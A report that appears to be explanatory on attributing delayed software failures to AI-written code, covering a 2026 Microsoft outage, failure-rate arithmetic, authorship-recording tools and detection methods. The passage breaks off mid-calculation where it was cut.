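# Tracing delayed failures to AI-written work

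## Delayed failures and three questions to ask about them

A piece of work can pass its tests and reviews and still contain a fault that nobody notices until months after it goes into use. Engineers call this a latent defect. Latent defects existed long before artificial intelligence, but AI tools now write a large part of new software and a growing number of documents and records. When something breaks long after release, an organization wants to know whether AI-written work was at fault, and whether such work breaks more often than work by people. Both are hard to establish by then, because the people who approved the work may have forgotten it or left, and months of later edits may have made it hard to trace. The methods that help come mainly from software reliability modeling, which estimates remaining faults from the failures seen so far; from the surveillance of medical devices after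 sale; and from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from associations.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage began at 16:20 UTC, late morning on the US East Coast, and ended at 16:10 UTC the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's findings by the consultancy 365Fanatic.

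The defect had been in place since July, when Microsoft began installing a Windows fix on its network gateway servers, which carry connections to Exchange Online and many other services. Under heavy load the fix could cause lock contention, in which many processes compete for the same locked resource and the backlog uses up a server's processor time and memory. Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but mostly on weaker machines. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the contention is worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft then installed the fix around the world over several weeks and saw no problems. The fix ran for more than three months "without impact", in Microsoft's words, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

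About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft Teams traffic moved onto the gateway that also carries Exchange Online, and isolated servers began to fail in some regions. Part of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. Servers locked up, the routing system sent their traffic to healthy servers, and those locked up as well. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the gateway lost more than 80% of its servers in under two hours.

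The age of the defect also slowed the repair. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained in a post, which Constantin quotes, that the company's usual tools for undoing a release could not quickly revert a change from several months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old code path, then restart each affected server twice.

Microsoft published a preliminary report on November 15 and a final one, *Post Incident Report* (2026), on November 20. Both name a latent defect, the shift of Teams traffic and reduced capacity. In the preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the loss of nearly 14% of capacity to an "unrelated issue from the previous day", but in the final report it attributed the reduction to planned maintenance. The final report's summary also lists peak traffic as a separate trigger and dates the defect only to "months earlier", so the July date comes from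 the preliminary report and Lamanna's post.

The discrepancy over capacity doesn't change the main finding. Lamanna wrote that the reduced capacity "had no impact on its own" (ABC News, *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage*, 2026). Microsoft goes further in its final report, stating that even together, the three conditions were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. An investigator who looked only at changes in the two days before the outage would have found the lost capacity and a routing shift but missed the July fix.

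The summary of Microsoft's final report has one sentence on the role of AI: "This change was not caused by AI tooling." Microsoft had already said on November 13 that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (Windows Central, *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*). Its denial of AI involvement stayed the same while its public account of the faulty change shifted. On November 13 it blamed an earlier "network capacity upgrade", which is not obviously the same as the Windows fix it named two days later.

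The denial may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check it. The defect was in a configuration that standard copies of Windows do not contain, and Microsoft keeps the code and its editing history private. Even the preliminary report went only to account administrators, and the wider public read it through journalists and bloggers. The summary gives no evidence for the denial. Checking it would require an authorship record, which is data saved when the work is made that shows which person, tool and model wrote each part. The claim would also need to be clearer, because "not caused by AI tooling" could mean that no AI tool wrote any of the fix, that a person wrote the faulty lines in a fix that AI otherwise helped to write, or that no AI agent installed it.

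### Defects, failures and the time between them

Here, a change is one unit of work accepted into a product, such as a merged pull request (a set of edits that a colleague has approved and added to the shared code). A defect is a fault in the work, and a failure is the visible event that the defect produces once its conditions are met. The July fix was a change with a defect, which produced a failure on November 12.

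Latency is the time from release to the first failure, which in this case was more than three months. It depends on circumstances as much as on the defect. If Teams traffic had moved to the same gateway on a busy day in September, the same defect might have caused a failure within weeks of release.

Exposure is how much work has been in use and for how long, and it is the denominator of a failure rate. A thousand changes in use for three months amount to 3,000 change-months. Calendar time is only a rough measure of exposure. The July fix was in use for months on servers around the world, but apparently spent very little of that time under the combination of load and reduced capacity that triggered the defect. Hours under heavy load would have been a more accurate denominator, for organizations that can count them.

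Censoring occurs when observation ends before an item has failed, so the observer knows only that the item takes longer to fail than the time watched. On November 1, the July fix was a censored observation. It would not have appeared in any list of past incidents, and an analyst who recorded it as "did not fail" would have mistaken an unfinished observation for a good result.

The same problem affects a whole organization's figures. An invented firm merges 2,000 changes a month, 1,000 written by AI and 1,000 by people. The firm knows the author class of every change (the label AI-written, human-written, mixed or unknown). To keep the arithmetic simple, none are mixed or unknown. Within a year of merging, 2% of the human-written changes and 3% of the AI-written changes cause one failure each. A month's changes therefore lead to 20 failures from human-written work and 30 from AI-written work.

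Suppose those 50 failures arrive evenly over the year. Three months after the merge, only 12 or 13 of them have happened. If the firm judges the month's work by its incident count at that point, it misses about three quarters of the failures the work will cause within the year. The newest work looks best in such a count because it has had the least time to fail. Real failures will not arrive so evenly, so the missing share may be larger or smaller, and the firm cannot tell its size from the count alone.

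### Three questions about the same fifty failures

After a full year, the firm knows about all 50 failures, and its managers ask how many of them are "due to AI". They could be asking at least three different questions.

One question is whether AI wrote the faulty part. To answer it, someone has to trace each failure to the change that introduced the defect, then find out who or what wrote that change. At the invented firm, AI wrote the faulty part in 30 of the 50 failures, or 60%. If Microsoft meant that no AI tool wrote the July fix, it has answered this question for a single failure.

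Another is how many failures would not have happened had people written everything. Here the firm has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If people had written all 2,000 changes and failed at their usual rate of 2%, the month's work would have produced 40 failures. It produced 50, so the excess is 10:

1,000 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 10

That is a fifth of all the failures and a third of those that trace to AI-written work. The other 20 failures in AI-written work match the number expected if people had written the same 1,000 changes.

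The figure of 10 depends on more assumptions than the figure of 30. It is correct only if people would have written the same changes and their 2% failure rate would have held for the work that AI did. The true excess is larger than 10 if the firm gives AI easier tasks, on which people might have failed less than 2% of the time, and smaller or possibly negative if AI gets the harder ones. People might also have written fewer changes. A firm without AI might have merged only 1,500 changes a month, and would then have had 30 failures, partly because it shipped less.

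The managers may also ask whether AI authorship caused a particular failure, say an outage that made a customer leave. Failure counts cannot show this directly. They do not identify which 10 of the 30 failures in AI-written work were added by AI authorship and which 20 would have happened anyway, and nobody can go back and have a person write the same change to see whether it fails. With further assumptions, the failure rates can at most put limits on the probability that AI authorship caused that failure. An engineer who examines the defect may learn more, for instance that the code calls a function that does not exist in the library it uses, but people make mistakes of that kind too.

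Confusing these questions leads to errors in both directions. A critic of AI tools could attribute all 30 failures to AI, which is three times the estimated excess. A defender could point out that people might have made any one of the 30 mistakes and conclude that AI added nothing, although the firm had 10 more failures than it would otherwise have expected. A truthful denial about one outage, like Microsoft's, also doesn't establish whether AI-written changes fail more often across the company.

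### Why a share of failures needs a share of work

The 60% figure is the one most likely to appear in a headline or a board meeting because it can be calculated without a comparison group. By itself, it doesn't measure risk. If AI-written changes at the firm failed at the same 2% rate as human-written ones, a month's work would produce 20 failures of each kind. The excess would be zero, but half of all failures would still trace to AI-written work because AI wrote half the changes.

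The general relation is short. Let *p* be the share of changes that AI wrote, and let *R* be the rate ratio, the failure rate of AI-written work divided by that of human-written work. When both kinds of work have been in use for the same time, the share of failures that trace to AI-written work is

*s* = *pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*)

For the firm, *p* is 0.5 and *R* is 1.5, which gives 0.75 / 1.25, or 60%. The table shows how this share changes with other values.

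| AI's share of changes | AI-written work fails half as often (*R* = 0.5) | Equally often (*R* = 1) | 1.5 times as often (*R* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 93% |

If AI writes 90% of the changes, more than four fifths of failures trace to AI-written work even when that work is half as likely to fail as human-written work. The share is only one in seven if AI writes 10% of the changes, even when its work is 50% more likely to fail. As AI writes more of the new code, which has happened at Google, its share of failures will tend to rise too, regardless of quality.

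An organization that knows both shares can turn the formula around and recover the rate ratio:

*R* = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

With 60% of failures and 50% of the work, this again gives 1.5. The result is only as accurate as the two shares, and the share of work must be measured over the work that could have produced the failures, which is often older than what the firm is merging today.

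Suppose the firm adopted AI only six months ago and people wrote all 2,000 monthly changes before then. Suppose also that the failure rates are the same as before, and that the failures from each month's changes are spread evenly over twelve months, ignoring any later ones. In the sixth month of AI use, AI-written changes cause 15 failures and human-written changes cause 30. A manager who sees that AI writes half of the new changes but accounts for only a third of the failures might well conclude that AI-written work is safer.

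The comparison is wrong because the month's failures come from a whole year of changes, of which AI wrote 6,000 and people wrote 18,000. The monthly failure rate is 0.25% for AI-written changes (15 of 6,000) and about 0.17% for those written by people (30 of 18,000), so the rate ratio is still 1.5. The AI-written changes will cause 180 failures within a year of merging, and only about 53 of those have happened so far.

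## Recording who wrote what when the work is made

The invented firm could calculate a rate ratio because it knew the author class of every change. A real organization knows this only if its people or tools record it as they work, since finished code doesn't reliably show who wrote it. Recording methods differ mainly in how small a piece of work they label. A trailer in the commit message labels a whole change, git notes and the Agent Trace format label lines, and Google logs the origin of every byte its engineers change.

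### Trailers in the commit message

Most software teams keep their code in git, a system that stores each set of edits as a commit, with a message and an identifier calculated from its contents. The message can end with trailers, which are lines in a fixed format. The "Co-authored-by" trailer began as a way to credit a second person, and some coding tools now add one with the tool's name.

A trailer takes almost no effort to add, but it doesn't show how much of a commit AI wrote. A commit with 400 AI-written lines can carry the same trailer as one in which AI suggested a single variable name. Rebasing, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the code, normally keeps the commit message, including the trailer. Squashing combines several commits into one with a new message, and the trailer survives only if a person or the hosting site copies it across. It then covers the whole combined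 commit, including the parts that people wrote. Git's "blame" command finds the commit that last touched a line, so if someone later moves or edits the code, it usually leads to that person's commit instead of the one with the trailer.

The Linux kernel project tried to make trailers compulsory, and its rule went through three versions in 2026. In the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, kernel developers first asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the AI tool and the model version. In July Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), in a patch that Corbet (2026) circulated as *[PATCH] coding-assistants*. Brauner argued that model names were free advertising and added "little or no useful information". Theodore Tso, whom Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, gave another reason: some contributors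 use unreleased products whose names may not be public. By early September the documentation had the shorter form.

In October kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the trailer. Only about 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3 up to then carried it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although AI use was probably much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the trailer out on purpose. By early November the request for it was gone from the Linux kernel documentation. Under the remaining rule, a person must review all AI-generated code, and only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to submit it.

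Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but they want to read it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that quotes a news report on the decision, objects that nobody will be able to tell readily whether AI introduced a defect. That is fair for the git history, but the kernel's public email archive keeps cover letters, so an investigator could recover part of the information by matching commits to emails. The trailer was also a poor basis for comparing failure rates when it was in use. A tenth of commits were tagged but AI use was much wider, so the untagged commits included both human-written and AI-written work and could not serve as a comparison group.

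### Line-level records in git notes

Git AI is an open-source extension to git that records authorship line by line. Each time a coding agent edits a file or runs a shell command, a small program called a hook compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. Lines that a person edits between agent runs count as human-written. When the person commits, Git AI gathers these marks into a git note, which is text attached to a commit without altering it. For each file, the note lists which lines each agent session wrote. It also gives each session's agent, model and human author, and a link to the full conversation, which is stored outside git.

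Git files each note under the identifier of its commit. Rebasing, squashing and amending create new commits with new identifiers, which would leave the notes attached to the old commits, so Git AI rewrites the notes. After a rebase, it replays each new commit in order and matches the lines to their original author, even where someone reordered or split the code while resolving a conflict, according to its version 1.0 announcement. After a squash, it merges the labels, so the combined commit still shows which lines came from which session. Labels also survive automatic reformatting, according to Git AI's *Track AI code from prompt to production*. Known gaps include files moved with `git mv` and two commands that rewrite or replace history.

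The records break more often than this suggests. Git AI's *Changelog* describes several teams that lost notes, or got wrong ones, after squash merges, rebases and contributions from forks (separate copies of a project). In very large repositories, with about 1,000 commits an hour, users' updates to the shared store of notes conflict, and some are dropped. Git AI has fixed many such faults and now offers a separate server for large repositories. But a fix may not restore records that are already lost, and an investigator of delayed failures works mostly with old records. Git AI is now part of OpenAI, which makes Codex, one of the agents Git AI tracks.

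### The Agent Trace format

*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the code editor company Cursor, is meant to let tools from different vendors read each other's authorship records. By April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) saw early signs of adoption, with support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode and from Git AI.

The specification includes an example record, which covers one commit and two files. The table goes through it for the first file.

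| Field | Value in the example | What it gives an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | 0.1.0 | The version of the format |
| `id` | A long unique identifier | A way to refer to this record |
| `timestamp` | January 23, 2026, 14:30 UTC | The time of recording, which is not the release date |
| `vcs` | git, with a 40-character commit identifier | The link from the record to the commit |
| `tool` | cursor, version 2.4.0 | The program that made the record |
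| `path` | src/utils/parser.ts | The file |
| `url` | A link to conversation 12345 | The prompts and replies, if the server still has them |
| `contributor` | Type "ai", with the model anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | The author class and the exact model |
| `ranges` | Lines 42 to 67, with a content hash | The AI-written lines and a fingerprint of their text |
| `related` | A link to a session | Further context |
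| `metadata` | Confidence 0.95 and a workspace number | Extra data that each vendor defines |

In the second file, a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote lines 10 to 25 in the same conversation. A trailer with a single model name would not have recorded the change of model. The other contributor types are "human", "mixed" and "unknown". "Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that AI edited.

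To find the author of a line, an investigator runs "blame" to get the commit that last touched it, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. The record's line numbers refer to the file as it stood at that commit. If the code has since moved, the investigator can use the content hash, a short string calculated from the text, to find the same passage elsewhere. Changing even one character normally changes the hash, so this doesn't work for code that has been edited.

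Cursor's Agent Trace specification does not define where to store the records or how to handle rebases and merges, for which Cursor expects different tools to try different solutions. It requires only a version, identifier, timestamp and file list, and its minimal valid record has no commit identifier, tool or model. An investigator who starts from a faulty commit could not look up such a record. The example record also breaks the format's rules, which allow a version number like 0.1 but not 0.1.0. An organization that adopts Agent Trace would benefit from requiring more of the fields.

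### Google's log of every changed byte

Google's tools log which editing feature produced each byte of code (roughly one character) as engineers work, according to *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers group code from inline completions, chat, agents and automated edits into one AI category and compare it with code written by people. They then transfer the labels to the submitted code, which requires tracking text that engineers revise, move or delete before submission. The researchers list this step as one possible source of error.

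For each line they calculate

*AIShare* = AI bytes / (AI bytes + human bytes)

and leave out bytes whose origin the log does not show. If AI produced 30 bytes of a 40-byte line and a person typed the other 10, the line's share is 0.75.

The next step is to label findings, which are warnings from programs that check code without running it. Such a warning often points to only a small part of the problem, so it takes the share of the whole line. If it covers several lines, it takes their average, weighted by length. Suppose a warning covers that 40-byte line and a 10-byte line that a person typed. Its share is

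(40 × 0.75 + 10 × 0) / 50 = 0.6

The warning then adds 0.6 to the AI count and 0.4 to the human count, so the researchers don't have to label mixed work as entirely AI or entirely human. For a function or a whole change, they add up the AI and human bytes across all its lines. They can then classify a change by the majority of its bytes. By this measure, mostly AI-written changes grew from 28% of C++ changes in April 2025 to 60% in March 2026.

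Proportions work better for averages over millions of lines than for a single failure. Suppose AI writes a correct 40-byte line and a person then introduces a defect by changing one byte, turning "<" into ">". Google's measure counts the line as 97.5% AI-written, while Git AI's rule labels it human-written, which correctly attributes the defect. But if AI had introduced the defect and the person had only corrected a misspelled name in the line, Git AI would still label the line human-written, which would attribute the defect to the wrong author. Someone investigating a single failure therefore needs the sequence of edits as well as the final label.

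Google's log has other limits. It begins in March 2025, so older code has no labels, and any organization that starts recording today will also have older work of unknown origin. AI and human features sometimes cover the same bytes. The researchers set fixed rules for these cases and repeated their analyses with those bytes excluded. Model names were masked or pooled in their data, so they could not tell whether older models caused most of the quality problems they found. Few other companies control their editors, code repository and review system closely enough to copy the method.

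### What else a later investigation needs

A useful authorship record also contains, or links to:

- the exact versions of the tool and model, so that an investigator who finds a defect typical of one model can search for its other changes
- the prompt or full session, which can show whether the fault was already in the request
- the type of task, and what the AI did in it
- the person who submitted the change and whoever reviewed it, including any AI reviewer
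- the tests, with their results and the conditions in which they ran
- the release date, the dates of each stage of the rollout and the systems that received the change
- the person or agent that installed it

In the Microsoft case, a record of the test conditions would have shown that the July fix was tested under load mostly on weaker machines. A record of what installed the fix would show whether "not caused by AI tooling" is true in one of its three possible meanings.

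Kernel developers discussed the AI's role in a task. In the replies to Corbet's patch, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent can easily add a note such as "[design, codegen, tests]" to its trailer. Another developer, whom Pinchart (2026) quotes in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, suggested labels ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". A plain "Assisted-by: LLM" doesn't distinguish between these kinds of assistance, which are very different for an investigator.

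Many organizations already have most of the other items in their review, test and release systems. They still need to connect those systems through the commit identifier and keep the data long enough. They also need to record the same fields for human-written changes, because otherwise they have nothing to compare the AI-written ones with.

### Whether signatures can help

Many organizations sign their software builds. A build attestation, in formats such as SLSA or in-toto, is a signed statement of which build system produced a file and from which commit. In-toto also supports other kinds of statements, so an attestation could include authorship data. It is simpler to use the attestation to trace a failed program back to its commit and look up the authorship record there.

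A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement was true. The build system receives only the finished commit, so if a developer pasted in AI-written code and labeled it human-written, the system would sign the wrong label.

If someone signs a commit closer to the moment of writing, later rebasing or squashing changes the commit they signed. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, Morrison's proposal to the internet standards body IETF, defines separate trailers for people, automated bots and AI tools, with an optional signature. The signature covers the commit's "tree hash", which git calculates from the project's files alone. Morrison intends this to let attribution survive both operations, and it should work when the files come out identical. But a rebase that brings in other people's edits changes the files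 and therefore the tree hash, so someone would have to sign again.

### How records go wrong

How much a missing record distorts the comparison depends on how the work is labelled instead. Suppose the invented firm's tools miss 200 of a month's 1,000 AI-written changes. If the firm labels those 200 "unknown", it still has 800 AI-written changes with 24 failures, and the rate ratio stays at 1.5. If it labels them "human-written", that group has 1,200 changes and 26 failures, and the ratio falls to 1.38. If it mislabels 900 changes this way, the ratio falls to 1.21. It is therefore safer to label work "human-written" only when a tool has recorded a person typing it, and to label everything else "unknown".

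An unknown class can mislead too. If the 200 missing changes are urgent fixes that fail 6% of the time, the remaining 800 have only 18 failures, and the ratio drops to about 1.13. The firm should track the size of the unknown class and compare its failure rate with that of the labeled work.

Tools that leave no mark are a common cause of gaps in the record. According to Git AI's changelog, Copilot's command-line tool and Codex changed the names of their editing tools and Cursor added a new one, and each time Git AI stopped tracking some AI edits without warning. This would appear in the data as a sudden drop in AI-written work among one tool's users just after an update, while the vendor's usage figures stay level. A firm can catch the problem by having an agent make a known edit after each update and using a script to check for the label. Running this test takes little work, but someone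 has to maintain it for every tool.

Code pasted from a chat window is harder to catch because no agent hook runs, and a line-level recorder will probably count it as human-written. It may show up as long blocks of "human" code that appear faster than anyone can type. Pasting from chat could be common. *Tracybot* (Khval, Albu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 24 people, most of them students, about a tool that links code to the prompts behind it. Of the 24, 22 used chat-based assistants and 15 used code-generating agents. A code editor could log pastes separately, but staff may see that as surveillance. Giving them an assistant inside the editor removes much of the reason to paste.

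Missing trailers can be deliberate. The maintainer who stripped them from patches would make one part of the kernel look in the data as if it had almost no AI-assisted commits. A company can refuse to merge any change that lacks an author class. This takes little effort, though people in a hurry may choose whichever label gets the change merged. An open project has less power to require labels. In another message in the July thread, a kernel developer wrote that the project could not enforce disclosure, because contributors can deny having used AI and "there is no definite proof".

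Staff may also hide AI use because they fear blame. Khval and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers under-reported their use to look good, and concerns about monitoring and micromanagement came up in their own evaluation. These concerns are reasonable, since Git AI also sells dashboards that show team leads usage patterns and live activity. Under-reporting shows up as heavy tool use with few AI-labeled commits from the same person. Automatic recording reduces it, and so does a credible promise not to use the records in performance reviews, though that promise means managers give up information they might want.

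Stored prompts create a privacy problem because they can contain passwords, customer data or remarks the developer meant to keep private. Git AI lets only the person who created a session read the raw transcript, which protects staff but may block an investigator once that person has left. The data then contains links that nobody can open. A firm can remove secrets before storage and allow access only for a named investigation, but this requires extra software and someone to approve requests. Khval and colleagues also list long-term storage as an unsolved problem for their tool. Deleting sessions early saves space and limits the privacy risk, but a firm that deleted them after 90 days would have lost the session behind a change like Microsoft's July fix before the outage.

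## Estimating authorship when no record was kept

Many delayed failures come from work that is older than a firm's authorship records. For that work, an investigator has two sources of evidence: traces that AI tools left in the version history, and the code. With either source, the investigator will miss much AI-written work and sometimes attribute a person's code to AI.

### Traces in the version history

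Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a research archive of more than 180 million git repositories for four types of trace. The table gives an example of each from the December 2024 copy of the archive. The last column gives the share of detections, across several tools, that were correct in samples the researchers checked by hand from the October 2025 and April 2026 copies.

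| Type of trace | Example | Found | Correct when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account: the agent commits under its own name and email | OpenHands | 7,972 commits | 100%, then 100% |
| Message signature: fixed text or a trailer in the commit message | Replit | 385,668 commits | 75%, then 91% |
| Author-name suffix: a developer's name followed by "(aider)", for example | Aider | 25,215 commits | 79%, then 87% |
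| Configuration file only: settings for a tool, with almost no trace in commits | GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects | 92% (April 2026 only) |

A configuration file shows that someone set up a tool for a project, but not which changes the tool wrote. Of 21,078 projects with a configuration file for Anthropic's Claude, 64% also had at least one commit with a Claude signature or from a Claude bot account.

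Some types identify far more commits than others. In the October 2025 copy, counting only commits from bot accounts would have found 28,154 of the 850,157 commits that the researchers attributed to the agent Claude Code, or 3.3%. Nearly all the rest had a person as the author and a Claude signature in the commit message.

Even the combined total is a lower bound, assuming that missed commits outnumber false matches. The researchers labeled 495 detections by hand, which shows how often a detection is right but not how many AI-written commits the search missed. It missed almost all of the work by OpenAI's Codex. AIDev, a separate dataset of pull requests by AI agents, lists Codex in 84,704 repositories, and the commit search found it in 37 of them. Codex's work usually arrives in squash merges, which erase the agent's name from the commit. False matches inflate the total, and about a quarter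 of the message signatures checked in the October 2025 copy were wrong. That figure covers several tools, so it can't be applied directly to Claude Code's total.

Small mistakes in the search patterns can greatly change the results. The original pattern for Replit matched four commits in the October 2025 copy, and the corrected one matched 312,705. A broad search for "codex" matched unrelated projects with that word in their names, and a search for author names matched people called Claude. A firm that searches its own history should first test its patterns on commits whose origin it knows.

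Some traces fall outside the four types, such as code comments that credit an AI tool. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) collected 35,278 such comments from Python and JavaScript files in 12,944 repositories. Unlike a trailer, a comment survives a squash merge, though anyone can delete it later.

The wording of a pull request can also help show whether an AI agent wrote it. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on pull requests by five AI agents and by people, after removing tool names, links and trailers. It separated the two groups with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are AI-written) with recall (the share of AI-written items that are flagged), and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.85 using only titles and descriptions, and 0.65 using only code. Agents have habits,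 such as GitHub Copilot opening 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan".

Ghaleb also found explicit signs of AI use in 334 (5%) of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev lists as human-written. A human comparison group selected by submitting account will therefore include some AI-written work.

### Classifiers that read the code

Many detectors measure how predictable code is, on the theory that AI-written code is more predictable than human-written code. They use a language model to assign a probability to each token (a word or part of one) in a file. Other detectors measure style, such as variable names and the density of comments, or features of the syntax tree, which represents the code's nested structure. Neural classifiers learn their own mix of cues from labeled examples.

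Classifiers trained on examples of human-written and AI-written code work well on code that resembles those examples. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on Python functions written by people and versions written by three OpenAI models. Given one new function of each kind, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI 96% of the time.

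Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar code. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a competition classifier whose macro F1 (the average of its scores for the AI and human classes) was 0.993 on validation data but 0.845 on a test with new programming languages and kinds of program. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) found a steeper drop. Their detectors averaged 0.63 on familiar languages and kinds of program, 0.42 when only the language was new and 0.20 when only the kind of program was new. Over the whole test, every detector they trained scored below random guessing.

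Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested detectors in October on code by newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Six detectors based on predictability did about as well as a coin toss. The researchers' own detector uses two versions of a small language model, one trained further on AI-written code and the other on human-written code. For each token *x* it calculates

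*score* = log *p*<sub>AI</sub>(*x*) − log *p*<sub>human</sub>(*x*)

where each *p* is the probability that one version gives the token after reading the code before it. Subtracting removes the effect of tokens that are predictable whoever writes them, such as a closing bracket. A high average over the file suggests AI.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written files, the best version of one detector caught 48% of the files that contained AI-written code, against 36% for the best earlier detector. It did just as well on code from four models that were absent from its training. Files with mixed authorship were harder to classify. A simpler version had a macro F1 of 0.89 on files that AI wrote from scratch, 0.50 on files that a person began and AI completed, and 0.45 on human-written files in which AI filled gaps. Labeling every file human-written would have scored about 0.39 on each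 of the last two. Editing can also hide AI authorship. When the researchers removed comments, the simpler version's catch rate fell from 47% to 21%.

False alarms are more common when detectors judge smaller pieces of code. On 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, Xu and colleagues' detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of files, but 9% to 10% of blocks of 8 or 16 lines and 17% of single lines. An investigator using them to check a single faulty line would wrongly attribute about one in six human-written lines to AI.

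*HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) reports similar trouble identifying AI-written lines in files where they alternate with human-written ones. The best F1 for single lines was 0.56, on trivial lines such as comments and lone brackets. Another detector found 99% of the substantive AI-written lines in one test, but only 27% of the lines it flagged were AI-written.

These results cast doubt on studies that use detectors to compare defects in AI-written and human-written code. For example, *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) looks for bugs associated with AI-written code, using several of the detectors that did no better than chance in Xu and colleagues' test. Its code dates from 2021 to 2025, and detectors may do better on code from older models. Even so, an association with bugs could reflect what the detectors flag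 instead of who wrote the code. Tran and colleagues relied on Google's editing log partly because detectors generalize poorly.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's developer puts into generated code so that someone with the right key or program can recognize it later. *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One rewrites finished code according to fixed rules, for example by choosing between two equivalent forms of a loop, but this kind of watermark is vulnerable to removal. The other shifts the model's choice of tokens as it writes, which can break the code because a program has less room for alternative wording than an essay.

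Ordinary maintenance can also damage a watermark. *SynMark* (2026) reports that existing methods have trouble tracing code after people rename variables, reformat it or restructure it. A watermark is even less likely to survive rewriting by another AI model. *CLASP* (2025) reports a watermark that remained largely readable after GPT-4o rewrote the code, but *RoCoMark* (November 2026) still calls resistance to such rewriting "a pressing research challenge". A watermark also has to be added when the model writes the code, so it can't identify older work from tools that didn't use one.

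### What missed labels do to the rate ratio

Suppose the invented firm has no authorship records but finds traces of AI in 60% of its AI-written changes, and counts everything else as human-written. A month's labeled group then has 600 changes and 18 failures. The other group has 1,400 changes, 400 of them really AI-written, and 32 failures. The true rate ratio is 1.5, but the firm sees

(18 / 600) / (32 / 1,400) = 1.31

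If the search covered only bot accounts and caught 3.3%, as in the search for Claude Code, it would label 33 changes, including about one that failed. The ratio would then be 1.20.

The ratio stays above 1 because the labeled changes still fail 3% of the time, while the failure rate of everything else approaches the firm's overall average of 2.5%. Even with very incomplete labels, the firm would therefore find that AI-written changes fail more often, although with one labeled failure a month it would need years of data to detect the difference. Missed labels distort the ratio more where AI writes most of the code. If AI wrote 90% of the changes, the overall average would be 2.9% and the ratio could drop to 1.03.

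False labels usually pull the ratio toward 1 as well. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of AI-written changes and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. At the firm, the false labels lower the ratio only from 1.31 to 1.27. But if AI wrote 5% of the changes, they would lower it from 1.48 to 1.18, because most of the flagged changes would be human-written. So false labels are the bigger worry in the first months after a firm adopts AI.

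Epidemiologists call such errors non-differential misclassification when they are equally likely whether or not the outcome occurred. They bias estimates toward no effect, with some exceptions, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. Daniotti and colleagues probably saw this bias in their data. Their estimate of the effect of AI use on programmers' output grew when they averaged the classifier's results over more functions per person, which reduces the error in each person's measured AI use.

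### Correcting the estimate with a checked sample

The firm can correct for missed labels by finding out who wrote a random sample of the unlabeled changes. If it checks 350 of the 1,400 and finds that AI wrote 100, it can estimate that AI wrote 400 of the 1,400. It also checks all 32 failures among the unlabeled changes and finds that 12 came from AI-written changes. Adding these to the labeled group gives 1,000 AI-written changes with 30 failures and leaves 1,000 human-written changes with 20, so the ratio is again 1.5.

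Relying on a sample of 350 checks adds uncertainty, and the corrected ratio could reasonably lie anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7. The small number of failures adds more. Even with perfect labels, a 95% interval based on 50 failures would run from about 0.9 to 2.6. Pooling a year of changes would therefore help the firm more than checking more changes from a single month.

With a classifier, the firm also has to correct for false labels. Let *T* be the total number of changes, *L* the number that the classifier labels as AI-written, *c* the share of AI-written changes that it catches and *f* the share of human-written changes that it wrongly flags. Then

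AI-written changes = (*L* − *fT*) / (*c* − *f*)

Daniotti and colleagues use this correction to estimate AI's share of code. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, a paper on vaccine studies, derives an equivalent correction for people who fell ill, so the firm can apply the formula to failures too. In the earlier example, with *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, the classifier labels 650 of 2,000 changes and 19 of 50 failures:

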